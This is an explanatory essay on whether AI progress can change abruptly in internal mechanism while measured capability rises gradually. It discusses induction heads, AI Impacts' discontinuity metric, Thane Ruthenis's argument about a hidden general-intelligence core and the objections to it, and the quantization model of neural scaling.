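# Whether AI progress can be discontinuous in mechanism but gradual in visible capability

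## What the question asks: mechanism, ability and measured performance

People usually describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by its results, such as a new model answering more test questions than the last one, finishing longer tasks or bringing in more money. A system's visible capability is this kind of performance, as measured by an outsider. The mechanism is whatever produces the performance. It can be a procedure that a single model has learned or, in the field as a whole, a method or design that researchers have invented.

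A new mechanism may form abruptly inside a model, which is a mechanistic discontinuity, while the model's scores keep rising as steadily as before. People disagree about whether this happens in AI. The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis has argued that a core of general intelligence could form inside a model before this was visible in the model's performance.

*Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries* (Destefano and Gray, 2016) gives an example from a video game. Nine people played Space Fortress, a shooting game long used in psychology, for 31 sessions of eight games each. Their average score followed a typical smooth learning curve, but each player's own score had plateaus, dips and leaps.

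In this game the player attacks a fortress while mines appear and chase the player. One player's score was flat from hour 15 to hour 18, fell in hour 19 and rose sharply in hour 20. The player appears, from the game's logs, to have adopted a new method, which was to weaken the fortress, stop firing until the next mine appeared, shoot the mine and then immediately destroy the fortress. In hour 19 the player flew worse and missed more shots, but destroyed as many fortresses and mines as before. The player used the new method much more over the next two hours.

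Here the method is the mechanism and the score is the visible capability. If Destefano and Gray read the logs correctly, the player was already working out a better way to play in hour 19, when the score was the lowest it had been for some time. In *Training-induced improvement in working memory tasks results from switching to efficient strategies*, Malinovitch, Jakoby and Ahissar (2020) linked method to score more firmly by teaching 14 people an efficient strategy for a memory task. Within two sessions, these people matched 14 others who had practised for 40 sessions without instruction. The successful learners in the second group reported finding the same strategy themselves.

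A latent capability is an ability that a system has but that its usual performance does not show. The idea is older than modern AI. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models using the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a model can track a character's false belief. A model may fail the test because it cannot answer in the required format, yet still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

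*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability more strictly. A model has a capability if its average score, over many versions of the question and the prompt, stays significantly above a baseline. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity directly) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Bringing out a latent capability is called elicitation. Many researchers also count a little further training as elicitation, but the more training one allows, the harder it becomes to tell whether the capability was already there or the training created it.

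### A mechanism forming inside a neural network

A neural network consists of simple processing units joined in layers. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, mostly the strengths of the connections between units. During training, the network repeatedly makes predictions, and an algorithm calculates how wrong they were and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

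A language model learns in this way to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower loss means better prediction. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, to examine later. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) saved 30 checkpoints in each run of a billion tokens, 20 of them in the first tenth of the run, because they expected the interesting changes to come early.

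A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are the most common measure of visible capability, but an imperfect one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of a mechanism forming abruptly. An attention head is a model component that carries information from one position in a text to another. In the circuit the paper describes, one head records at each token which token came before it. Another, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If an unusual surname has appeared once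 in an article, the circuit can predict the rest of the name when its first syllable appears again.

A model that uses earlier text should predict better late in a passage than near the start. Olsson and colleagues therefore compared the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. This means the probability the model gave the correct token was typically less than 1.2 times as high at the later position before the rise, and about 1.5 times as high after it. Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss, which averages over all tokens, showed only a small bump.

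The causal link is well supported for small models. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the induction heads and the benefit appeared at about the same time, and Olsson and colleagues could observe this at only 15 points in training.

Even in this case, Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy always improved slightly after the internal change. They measured the internal change by how strongly individual heads behaved like induction heads, and accuracy by how often the whole model completed a repeated sequence correctly. Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so a model that has lifted the right token from last place among 50,257 to second place gets no credit. During this short period, the mechanism is at work but the ability is latent. The lag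 is the delay between the formation of a mechanism and its full effect on performance.

### Three timescales

Change can be sudden within one training run, across models of increasing size, or over the history of the field. A jump on one of these scales does not imply a jump on the others.

The induction jump belongs to the single run. Plotted against size instead, the score is nearly flat: Olsson and colleagues found about 0.4 nats in finished models of many different sizes, provided they had more than one layer. Nor does size affect the timing. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads appear after a number of training tokens $N$ given by

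$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of text passages that the model processes per update, $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens and $T$ is a constant. The formula has no term for model size, and it fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters closely.

The same jump would not show up on a chart of the best AI system each year. In a large model, it happens 1 or 2 percent of the way through training, long before anyone would release the model, so every system on the chart has already gone through it.

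Performance can also jump from one year to the next without a jump inside any training run. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the research group AI Impacts cites a 2007 jump in computer chess equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. Programmers wrote the leading chess programs of that period largely by hand, so the jump could not have happened while a neural network was being trained.

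Progress can also be gradual as model size increases but abrupt over calendar time. If an ability rises steadily with size, for example, the best result each year will still jump when a company trains a model a hundred times larger than any before it.

### How many years is a jump worth?

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. A discontinuity of ten to a hundred years is moderate, and one of a hundred years or more is large. The 2007 jump in chess arrived less than ten years early, so it is too small to count as either.

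For a trend that rises in a straight line, the calculation is

$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

where $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the previous and new values, $t_0$ and $t_1$ their dates, and $r$ the earlier rate of progress per year. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through a case. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate and took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the logarithms of the values take the place of the values.

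The answer depends on what one measures. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight. They may not have been an advance at all in energy per unit of cost, though the evidence on cost is weak.

The size of a discontinuity depends just as much on the curve fitted to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. A researcher has to judge which curve fits best, and with sparse data several may fit about equally well.

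In a field that moves as fast as AI, a discontinuity of only a few years may also reflect a steep trend more than a modest advance. A tenfold advance equals 3.3 years of progress if performance doubles every year, but 116 years if it doubles every 35 years, before the small deduction for time elapsed. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 drew researchers to deep learning, fell short of a ten-year discontinuity in error rate, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

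The method also does not count some steep rises as discontinuities. If a quantity stays flat for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress at once, $D$ is zero. AI Impacts excludes the moment when a quantity first rises above zero, because otherwise every new invention would count as infinitely many years of progress. Both choices make sense for studying departures from a trend, but they mean that $D$ can miss an ability that arrives late or appears for the first time. $D$ also carries no information about mechanism.

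Some writers on AI forecasting object to the word "continuous" because they want to know whether the future will resemble the past, and mathematical continuity does not settle that. Smooth growth can still be very fast, as with hyperbolic growth, which has no breaks and eventually outruns any exponential. An S-shaped curve is also smooth, but nobody can tell from its flat early part when it will turn upward or how high it will go. A staircase with even steps is easy to predict even though it is discontinuous.

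The confusion has practical consequences because forecasters often assume there will be warning if the curve is gradual. They reason that if capability grows in small steps, a slightly less dangerous system will come before any very dangerous one, and people will have time to react. This argument is based on visible capability, so it holds only to the extent that visible capability reflects what a system could do.

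### Four combinations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cautions that changes inside a model and changes in its behaviour need not happen at the same time, and that either can be sudden while the other is gradual. Within training runs, mechanisms do sometimes change suddenly while performance changes gradually. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports many abrupt changes in what a model has learned, most of which don't show up in a loss curve averaged over all the data.

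| | Performance changes suddenly | Performance changes gradually |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism changes suddenly** | Induction heads form, and prediction from earlier text improves in the same short window, as Olsson and colleagues observed | Many separate breakthroughs add up to one smooth loss curve, as in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* |
| **Mechanism changes gradually** | In grokking, a general solution builds up slowly inside a network before accuracy on unseen examples leaps | A player's aim steadies a little with each hour of practice, and the score creeps up with it |

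Aggregation and lag can each put a case in the top right cell. Aggregation means averaging many skills, tasks or runs into a single number. The nine Space Fortress players' scores jumped at different times, so their average rose smoothly, though each jump was clear in the player's own scores. With lag, a mechanism might form today but improve performance only next year. Separating the average into its parts today would not reveal the mechanism, because none of the parts would have changed yet. An observer would have to look inside the model or find a way to elicit the ability early.

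## The argument that a core of general intelligence forms before performance shows it

Ruthenis argues for such a lag in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. Most of the essay explains why Ruthenis expects developers to get only one chance at alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals they intend. The claim about a hidden mechanism appears partway through, as a caveat.

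The argument starts from the premise that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, so there must be a moment when a model acquires it. The new core may at first be too weak to affect much of what the model does, in which case the change inside the model comes before the change in its abilities. Testing the model from outside could not reveal that the core had formed, because a weak general intelligence and a very good system without one behave alike. Readers challenged each of these steps in the comments under the essay, and Ruthenis replied to many of them.

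### An all-or-nothing property

The core would be a single general ability that makes many other abilities much easier to acquire. Ruthenis describes it in several ways, including as a generator of heuristics, or rules of thumb. A system with the core would quickly work out how to do well in an unfamiliar environment, without much trial and error.

The main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. A system that falls just short is much more limited. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether the brackets match in a text of unlimited length, however fast it runs, because the text can contain more nested brackets than the machine has states to count them.

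Ruthenis also cites probability theory. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning lead to a single set of rules, so anything that reasons correctly under uncertainty has to follow those rules. If general intelligence resembles these two cases, it is either present or absent, and every system that has it works in the same basic way.

The analogies show only that such properties exist. Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is one of them by pointing to how people use abstraction. People group chess moves into a strategy or traders into a market, then reason about the whole directly, by rules that have little to do with the parts. Ruthenis sees nothing that people could not model this way if they had pen and paper to make up for limited memory. Ruthenis also argues that any capable agent would need the same ability, since the world is larger than its mind and it cannot know in advance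 which abstractions it will need.

The commenter cfoster0 asked what the world would look like without this property. Ruthenis answered that animal minds would be more varied, and that people would sometimes watch an octopus succeed through a series of actions they could never understand. As cfoster0 replied, people did once find animals, and most of nature, incomprehensible, and slowly came to understand them once language let people pool what they had learned. Slow accumulation explains that history at least as well as universality does. Another reader doubted that anyone could check the claim, since people do not know what they do not know.

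The analogy to Turing-completeness also has a problem, because Turing-completeness assumes unlimited memory, which no brain or computer has. One commenter could see a binary difference between minds only by focusing on that assumption, and otherwise saw a wide range of ability. When they tried to treat general intelligence as binary, they alternated between doubting that humans have it and believing that most animals and language models do.

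A different commenter offered a mathematical comparison, the sum of a geometric series:

$$S = a + ar + ar^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r} \qquad (0 < r < 1)$$

Here $a$ can stand for the value of a system's first idea, and $r$ for the value of each later idea relative to the one it builds on. The total rises from $2a$ at $r = 0.5$ to $10a$ at $r = 0.9$, and becomes infinite at $r = 1$. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in a smoothly varying quantity produces a large change in behaviour.

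But the total is infinite only if the series never ends. If it stops after 10 terms, the total is $6.5a$ at $r = 0.9$, $10a$ at $r = 1$ and $15.9a$ at $r = 1.1$, with no jump as $r$ passes 1. If it stops after 100 terms, the totals are about $10a$, $100a$ and $138{,}000a$. The effect of crossing the threshold is therefore hard to notice in a system that takes only a few steps, but becomes dramatic as the number of steps grows.

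This partly supports Ruthenis's argument, because it shows how a system could acquire an all-or-nothing property without a visible jump. But it also means that the property alone gives no reason to expect a jump later. To judge whether one is likely, we also need to know how long a chain of its own ideas the system can build.

### A threshold crossed long ago

cfoster0 had a more serious objection, which was that a threshold might exist and be very low. It takes little to be Turing-complete. Rule 110 qualifies, and it is only a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If thinking is similar, the neural networks of about 1995 may already have had what they needed. A universal machine still needs good programs, and being universal does not make them any easier to find.

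On this view, developing general intelligence is mostly a matter of accumulating concepts, skills and knowledge. cfoster0 asked whether Ruthenis expected the break to come in a mind's architecture, in its learning algorithm or in what it learns. Architecture does have a sharp threshold, but combining a memory with a simple control unit passes it, and computers did so decades ago. General-purpose algorithms also exist already, including AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings. Approximations to AIXI have not brought a corresponding leap in results. What people have learned did change enormously after language appeared, but it built up continuously.

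Another reason for cfoster0's doubt was the history of AI. People once thought that logic, strategy games, language and art each required some core of generality, but researchers then built systems that could do them piece by piece.

Ruthenis replied that if universal thinking were simple and did not need a large body of knowledge to work on, researchers would have worked it out in the last century with symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. cfoster0 answered that symbolic AI did succeed, producing planning programs, proof assistants and programming languages, but that people stopped calling these AI. In any case, a low threshold does not imply that a system will easily gain useful abilities after crossing it.

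Ruthenis then distinguished general intelligence from Turing-completeness. A universally capable system must be able to model any environment and have a planning algorithm that can use any of those models. A system without such a planner might model a new field accurately and still need practice before it could act on that model.

Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has lost all memory of tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win easily. The person may spend part of the hour playing imaginary games, but even those would not start with random moves, because the rules alone are enough to work out that the centre square is a good one. It lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and an edge square on two. For Ruthenis, general intelligence is whatever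 performs this analysis before any practice.

The example is good evidence that people can plan from a description, but much weaker evidence for a separate, all-or-nothing algorithm. The person has forgotten one game but still understands turns, lines and blocking an opponent, and has had years to acquire such ideas, largely through language. Nobody can run the test on an animal either, because, as cfoster0 pointed out, an animal without language could not learn from a description of the rules even if it had the universal planner.

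Ruthenis granted that many animals might have the general-intelligence algorithm but use it on less impressive content. If chimpanzees have the algorithm, it cannot be what separates them from people. Ruthenis also maintained that language and culture are impossible without the algorithm, which may be true. But cfoster0 can explain the gap between chimpanzees and people with language and culture alone, and neither offered an observation that required anything more.

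A low threshold would place the hidden mechanistic discontinuity in the past. AI would have crossed the threshold decades ago, and visible capability would have been catching up since then as systems acquired better content. This would still be an abrupt change in mechanism followed by gradual progress, with an extremely long lag. But it would undermine Ruthenis's warning, because the systems researchers study today would already be past the threshold.

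### A weak core inside a strong system

If the threshold is instead still ahead, a new core might make little difference at first. Ruthenis gives four reasons for this, each with a human parallel. The core may have little computing power, just as some people have less working memory than others. The model may seldom use it, just as people don't reason carefully when they aren't concentrating. Learned heuristics may override it, just as instincts can override deliberate decisions. And the model may lack skill in directing it, just as some people reason less well than others who are equally intelligent. Ruthenis adds that humans spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers after reaching modern brain size.

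These weaknesses would hide the core in different ways. If a model's heuristics are right 70 percent of the time, and a new core decides 1 percent of cases and gets 90 percent of those right, the model's overall score rises from 70 to 70.2 percent, which nobody would notice. Aggregation is hiding the change, since an evaluator who could pick out those cases would see a jump of 20 points. If the core is still unskilled and right only 70 percent of the time, accuracy doesn't change even in those cases, and only then does the delay come from lag.

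One commenter questioned how a weak core would become strong, because today's models cannot give themselves more computing power or rewrite themselves, and the commenter could not see how training would let the core do either. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence would probably need some ability to reprogram itself while running. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, this might mean something as exotic as using the input text as a programming language. Ordinary training could strengthen the core more modestly, by adjusting the parameters so that its output has more influence on the model's answers. That would be enough for a gradual rise, but would not give the core as much control over the rest of the mind as Ruthenis envisions.

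In a footnote, Ruthenis gives as the baseline a core that is powerful from the start, perhaps because it grows out of a planning component that already has plenty of resources and authority. The essay assumes a weak start because this is the more hopeful case, then argues that developers would waste the opportunity anyway. While the core's contribution was a "rounding error", methods that ignored it would work well and methods aimed at it would look like a poor use of effort. By the time the core controlled so much of the model's behaviour that developers could not ignore it, the system would probably be much smarter than people.

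Another commenter accepted the threshold but expected more warning. Some programming languages are Turing-complete but so awkward that almost nobody would use them. The commenter compared a mind that had only just become general to such a language, because it would first have to build up the mental equivalent of libraries of useful code. Humans are barely over the threshold themselves, the commenter suggested, which is why training an aeronautical engineer takes years. If so, outsiders would see a long period of improvement between the formation of the core and anything superhuman.

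### When the lag almost disappears

The lag would be very short in what Ruthenis calls an agency overhang, where the resources a new ability can use are already in place when it appears. Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 were not generally intelligent, and that developers did not yet know how to train them to pursue goals in a sustained way. If models could do so much without a core, developers were already giving them far more computing power and training than a minimal core would need. Once someone found a way to encourage general intelligence even slightly, the core could use all of these resources immediately.

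In that case, the model would go from having a new core to being strongly superintelligent within a few steps (parameter updates) of a single training run. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints in each of their runs, which would probably be too few to catch such a change. Outsiders would see only that the next model was far better than the last, so the jump in mechanism would also be a jump in visible capability.

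Ruthenis considers how developers could use even this short interval. They could run a detector for the core throughout training, stop as soon as it detected anything, and study the weak general intelligence that had formed. This would require tools for reading a model's internals that did not exist in 2023, and pausing often enough could make training much slower and more expensive. The system might also already be dangerous.

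The argument therefore allows for delays from thousands of years, as with early humans, to a few training steps. The length of the delay depends largely on how many of the things a core needs are already in place when it forms. Unless one can estimate this separately, the argument does not predict any particular delay, and a gradual rise and a sudden one could both seem to confirm it.

### The comparison with grokking

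Ruthenis compares the arrival of general intelligence to grokking. As Ruthenis describes it, training slowly builds some machinery, with no effect visible from outside until the machinery is complete, when it "snaps together" and makes the model sharply more capable.

This is hard to square with the weak core, which forms abruptly and affects performance gradually or late.

The two are compatible if training builds the parts of a general reasoner before connecting them. The parts might form over a long period without any of them making the model general. A last change would then connect them, and on an all-or-nothing definition the model would become generally intelligent at that moment. The new core might still be weak for a while before performance rose sharply. Ruthenis suggests something like this in the comments, saying that general intelligence arises once a model has a critical mass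 of heuristics and concepts and some component starts to work as a universal machine that can operate on them.

This version is coherent, but much less of it is discontinuous. If the last change is one small parameter update among millions, the model's internals have changed gradually and only the label has changed abruptly. A real mechanistic discontinuity would require the model to start working differently in a way researchers could detect inside it, such as by routing many unrelated tasks through the same new planner.

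The comparison with grokking also leaves little room for a lag between the core forming and performance improving. In Ruthenis's account of grokking, the model becomes more capable when the machinery is complete. That matches the agency overhang, in which everything the core needs is already available when it forms, but not the scenario in which the core initially lacks resources. Both of the essay's scenarios involve the same slow preparation, but only the second combines an abrupt change in mechanism with a delayed change in performance.

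### Universality without a jump

One commenter agreed with Ruthenis that universality is binary but rejected most of what Ruthenis inferred from it. The commenter expected a model's heuristics to become more complex and more general along fairly continuous trends. The model would become universal when those trends passed some level, but its capability would not jump at that point, and language models might plausibly have passed it already. The geometric series with only 10 terms behaves the same way.

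Ruthenis replied that universality makes a system self-sustaining. Before reaching it, a system needs experiments or training signals to correct its heuristics whenever it enters a new field. Afterwards, it can form a new concept and keep building others on top of it, until it thinks mainly in chains of its own concepts.

The commenter accepted that a feedback loop of this kind could begin, but did not see why it should be much more powerful than existing loops, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI. The commenter also noted that the subject had changed, because a feedback loop alters how fast capability grows without immediately changing its level. A large enough change in the growth rate would still have many of the same consequences as a jump.

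AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity illustrates the difference. Suppose a capability has been growing by 2 units a year and then begins to grow by 10. After a month it is only a third of a year ahead of the old trend, but after five years it is 20 years ahead. The mechanism changed on a particular day, and capability began to grow faster that day but did not jump. This seems the most defensible form of Ruthenis's claim, because it doesn't require a hidden period in which the core does nothing, and it still explains why observers would underestimate the change at first.

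Whether the bend would be sharp depends on how far a system can get by thinking alone. Ruthenis assumes that existing data already determine many results that nobody has found, so a fast enough thinker would not have to wait for new experiments. He cites AI systems that solve protein folding better than any hand-designed algorithm. This is a fair example of an unnoticed solution in existing data, but the systems that found it were narrow and learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. It is therefore also an example of a major advance made without a general core.

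### Evidence that could count against the argument

The claim that outside tests cannot detect a weak core depends on an account of how language models succeed. Ruthenis gives the example of telling a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asking for 3 plus vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. Ruthenis argues that the model has a ready-made procedure with an empty slot for the variable's name, and that more abstract procedures have slots for whole equations or whole kinds of mathematics. Such a model would have vast crystallised intelligence, meaning stored knowledge and methods, but no fluid intelligence, the ability to devise new methods.

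Induction heads are a small, well-documented example of a fixed procedure that works on unfamiliar content, since they can complete a surname that was not in the model's training data. With enough such procedures, a model could pass almost any ordinary test. Even success at a newly invented game would be little proof of general intelligence, because the best way to play might be a blend of strategies from games the model already knew. Inventing a new field of science would be proof, but Ruthenis thought that only a strongly superintelligent system could do it, by which time the test would be too late.

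Ruthenis considered a test between these extremes: train a model on everything known up to a certain date and see whether it could make later discoveries. If the gap between the cutoff and the discoveries is short, the model may succeed by combining, say, a physics insight and a piece of biology that no single person happened to know together. If the gap runs from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too, and any system that passed would already be dangerous. Ruthenis conceded that some gap in between should work, but it was unclear how anyone would find it.

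A commenter asked how Ruthenis knows that humans are generally intelligent if behaviour reveals so little. The commenter's own answer would have been science. Ruthenis relied on introspection, the apparent universality of human thought and the lack of anything that people have proved unable to model. But the last of these is evidence from behaviour, because it is a record of what people have done. Ruthenis could reply that human science as a whole goes far beyond anything stored procedures could achieve. By the same standard, the combined work of many AI systems over a long period could also be evidence of general intelligence, even if no single test of one model settled the matter.

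It helps to distinguish a test that proves nothing from one that proves only a little. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{core}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{no core}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{core})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{no core})} \times \frac{P(\text{core})}{P(\text{no core})}$$

The first fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. If it is exactly 1 for every test, no result can change the estimate. Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had fluid intelligence at under 2 percent. Starting from 2 percent, one success that is three times as likely with a core as without one raises the figure to about 6 percent, and five independent successes like it raise the figure to 83 percent. Real tests are seldom independent, since one large store of memorised methods could help with all of them, but weak evidence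 from many tests can still add up.

Ruthenis also treats behaviour as evidence, citing the "stale" ideas of 2023 models and their lack of scientific breakthroughs as signs that they had no core. That inference works only if a model with even a weak core would probably have done better. If so, better results from later models must count as evidence that those models have a core.

In the comments, a reader suggested testing models on invented games, new mathematical structures and fresh problems from mathematics competitions. Ruthenis agreed that a test would have to look something like this and sketched one. Researchers would choose an obscure branch of mathematics, withhold everything discovered in it after a certain date and guide the model through the later discoveries in small steps. No single step would require genius, but the model would have to keep reusing ideas it had just formed.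 A weak general intelligence could pass such a test, so the claim that outside tests cannot work amounts to saying that good ones are hard to design.

That is a reasonable position, and it makes the argument much easier to defend. If no behaviour short of superintelligence counted as evidence of a core, steady progress would be equally compatible with a core that does not exist, one that has not yet formed and one that formed last year and is still weak, so nothing could refute the argument before the disaster it predicts. Ruthenis has similarly complained that it is hard to falsify the view that ever larger models will lead to AGI, because its supporters can always ask for another tenfold increase in size.

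*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take* also drew criticism for its long chain of assumptions. One reader observed that an argument that depends on more than ten claims would probably fail even if each were 90 percent certain. Ten independent claims, each 90 percent likely, have only a 35 percent chance of all being true. The same reader wanted an example of a puzzling phenomenon in machine learning that Ruthenis's model explained better or more simply than others did. Ruthenis instead offered evidence from human psychology, such as people's wish to make consistent decisions.

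In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a follow-up from December 2023, Ruthenis defended this view by arguing that it did not really conflict with empirical studies of current models, because the theory and the studies were about different things. This defence is sound if current models lack a core. But whether they lack one is disputed, and settling it requires evidence about current models.

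Evidence from inside a model would be the most direct. If researchers found that a model could form and reuse new concepts across many fields using separate circuits, with no shared planner, a single core would look unnecessary. Behaviour could also count as evidence if people state their predictions beforehand. One commenter predicted that a good test would find modest fluid intelligence in the models of 2023 and a roughly continuous increase after that, with no sudden jump from none to the human level. Ruthenis published more specific predictions in 2025, which can be checked against AI progress since then.

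## How many sudden changes add up to a smooth curve

A weak core would escape notice mainly because its effects came late. Aggregation can hide an abrupt change even when its effects are immediate.

Suppose a test has 1,000 unrelated tasks, and a model learns each one overnight, going from always failing it to always passing it. If the model learns one task a day, its score rises by a tenth of a percentage point each day, and the graph rises steadily. Each jump changes the score immediately, but by too little to see. If the model instead learned 400 tasks on the same night, its score would jump by 40 percentage points. Averaging therefore produces a smooth curve only if the jumps are small compared with the total and happen at different times.

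Real learning curves are usually smooth too, but they flatten out. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) cites Wright's discovery that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. This is a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The error of neural networks also falls as a power law with more data, parameters and computing power, and the exponents stay stable over five or six orders of magnitude.

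The paper links the shape of the curve to how often a learner meets each situation. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. With 1,000 of them, each mastered at the first encounter, about 37 percent are still new to the learner after 1,000 encounters, and under 1 percent after 5,000. If a few situations are common and a long tail of others is rare, the learner takes longer and longer to meet the remaining ones, and the error follows a power law.

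### Why the total follows a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of neural networks. They proposed that a network learns in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta, after the packets of energy in Max Planck's physics. A quantum can be a fact, a small algorithm or a basic skill, and the network either has it or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently needed skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law. The share of predictions that depend on the $k$th most common skill is

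$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how quickly skills become rare, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose each prediction depends on exactly one skill. Its loss is $b$ if the network lacks the skill and a lower value, $a$, if the network has it. After the network has learned the first $n$ skills, its average loss is

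$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum covers the skills the network still lacks, and replacing it with an integral gives the expression on the right. The excess loss (the part above the floor $a$) therefore falls as a power of the number of skills learned.

When $\alpha = 1$, $p_k$ is about $0.608/k^2$, so the most common skill covers 61 percent of predictions, the second 15 percent and the tenth 0.6 percent.

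| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Share of these that the next skill fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

Every skill in this example arrives all at once, but only the first few cause visible jumps. In general, the next skill removes roughly $\alpha/n$ of the excess loss, so the curve gets smoother as learning goes on.

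To predict how loss changes with network size, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A network ten times as large then has room for ten times as many skills, and the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters.

For data, they assumed that a network learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number $\tau$ of examples of it. With $D$ examples in total, the rarest skill it can learn satisfies $D\,p_n = \tau$. If $\alpha = 1$ and each skill takes 100 examples, a million examples are enough for about 78 skills and a hundred million for about 780. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the excess loss to a tenth. In general, the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. A similar argument gives the same exponent for the number of training steps.

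### Does language divide into separate skills?

Michaud and colleagues first tried the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network received a string of 100 bits and had to predict whether the number of 1s at three particular positions was odd or even. The positions differed between subtasks, and extra bits identified the subtask. Some subtasks were much more common than others, with frequencies following a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at a different time for each, but the average loss followed a smooth power law.

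This shows the process can work. But the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data, so it gives little evidence about whether language has the same structure.

For language, they used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, and measured the loss on about 10 million tokens. The loss followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.083 for the six smaller models, but not for the largest. Taken literally, an exponent this low means a model needs more than 4,000 times as many skills to halve its excess loss.

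Predictions of some individual tokens improved sharply at one model size, as they would if they depended on a single skill. Most improved at several sizes, which Michaud and colleagues attributed to several skills contributing to the same prediction, much as many genes contribute to some human traits. This explanation is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any gradual improvement.

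Michaud and colleagues also warned that the sharp improvements might be noise, since they trained only one model of each size. Later work makes noise a less likely explanation for sudden changes during training. Barez and colleagues describe a study that followed a million tokens through five training runs and found that sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens recurred at consistent points across runs.

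Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. In one group, the model was continuing a numbered sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The researchers measured an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so they considered the two values compatible.

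But this is a weak test, because we can't tell from the measurement whether a model needs 18 or 4,000 times as many skills to halve its excess loss. The factor of 18 comes from an exponent of −1.24, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.24$.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually gives too low an exponent for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts that the two exponents are equal. This seems closer to published results, though the model also fails in some cases.

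Skills may not be independent either. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills appear in a stable order across models, which reflects how complex skills build on simpler ones. Frequency alone would not produce such dependencies. Michaud and colleagues had anticipated this problem, but they considered it riskier to assume that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They accepted that a process that is smooth at every level might be a simpler explanation.

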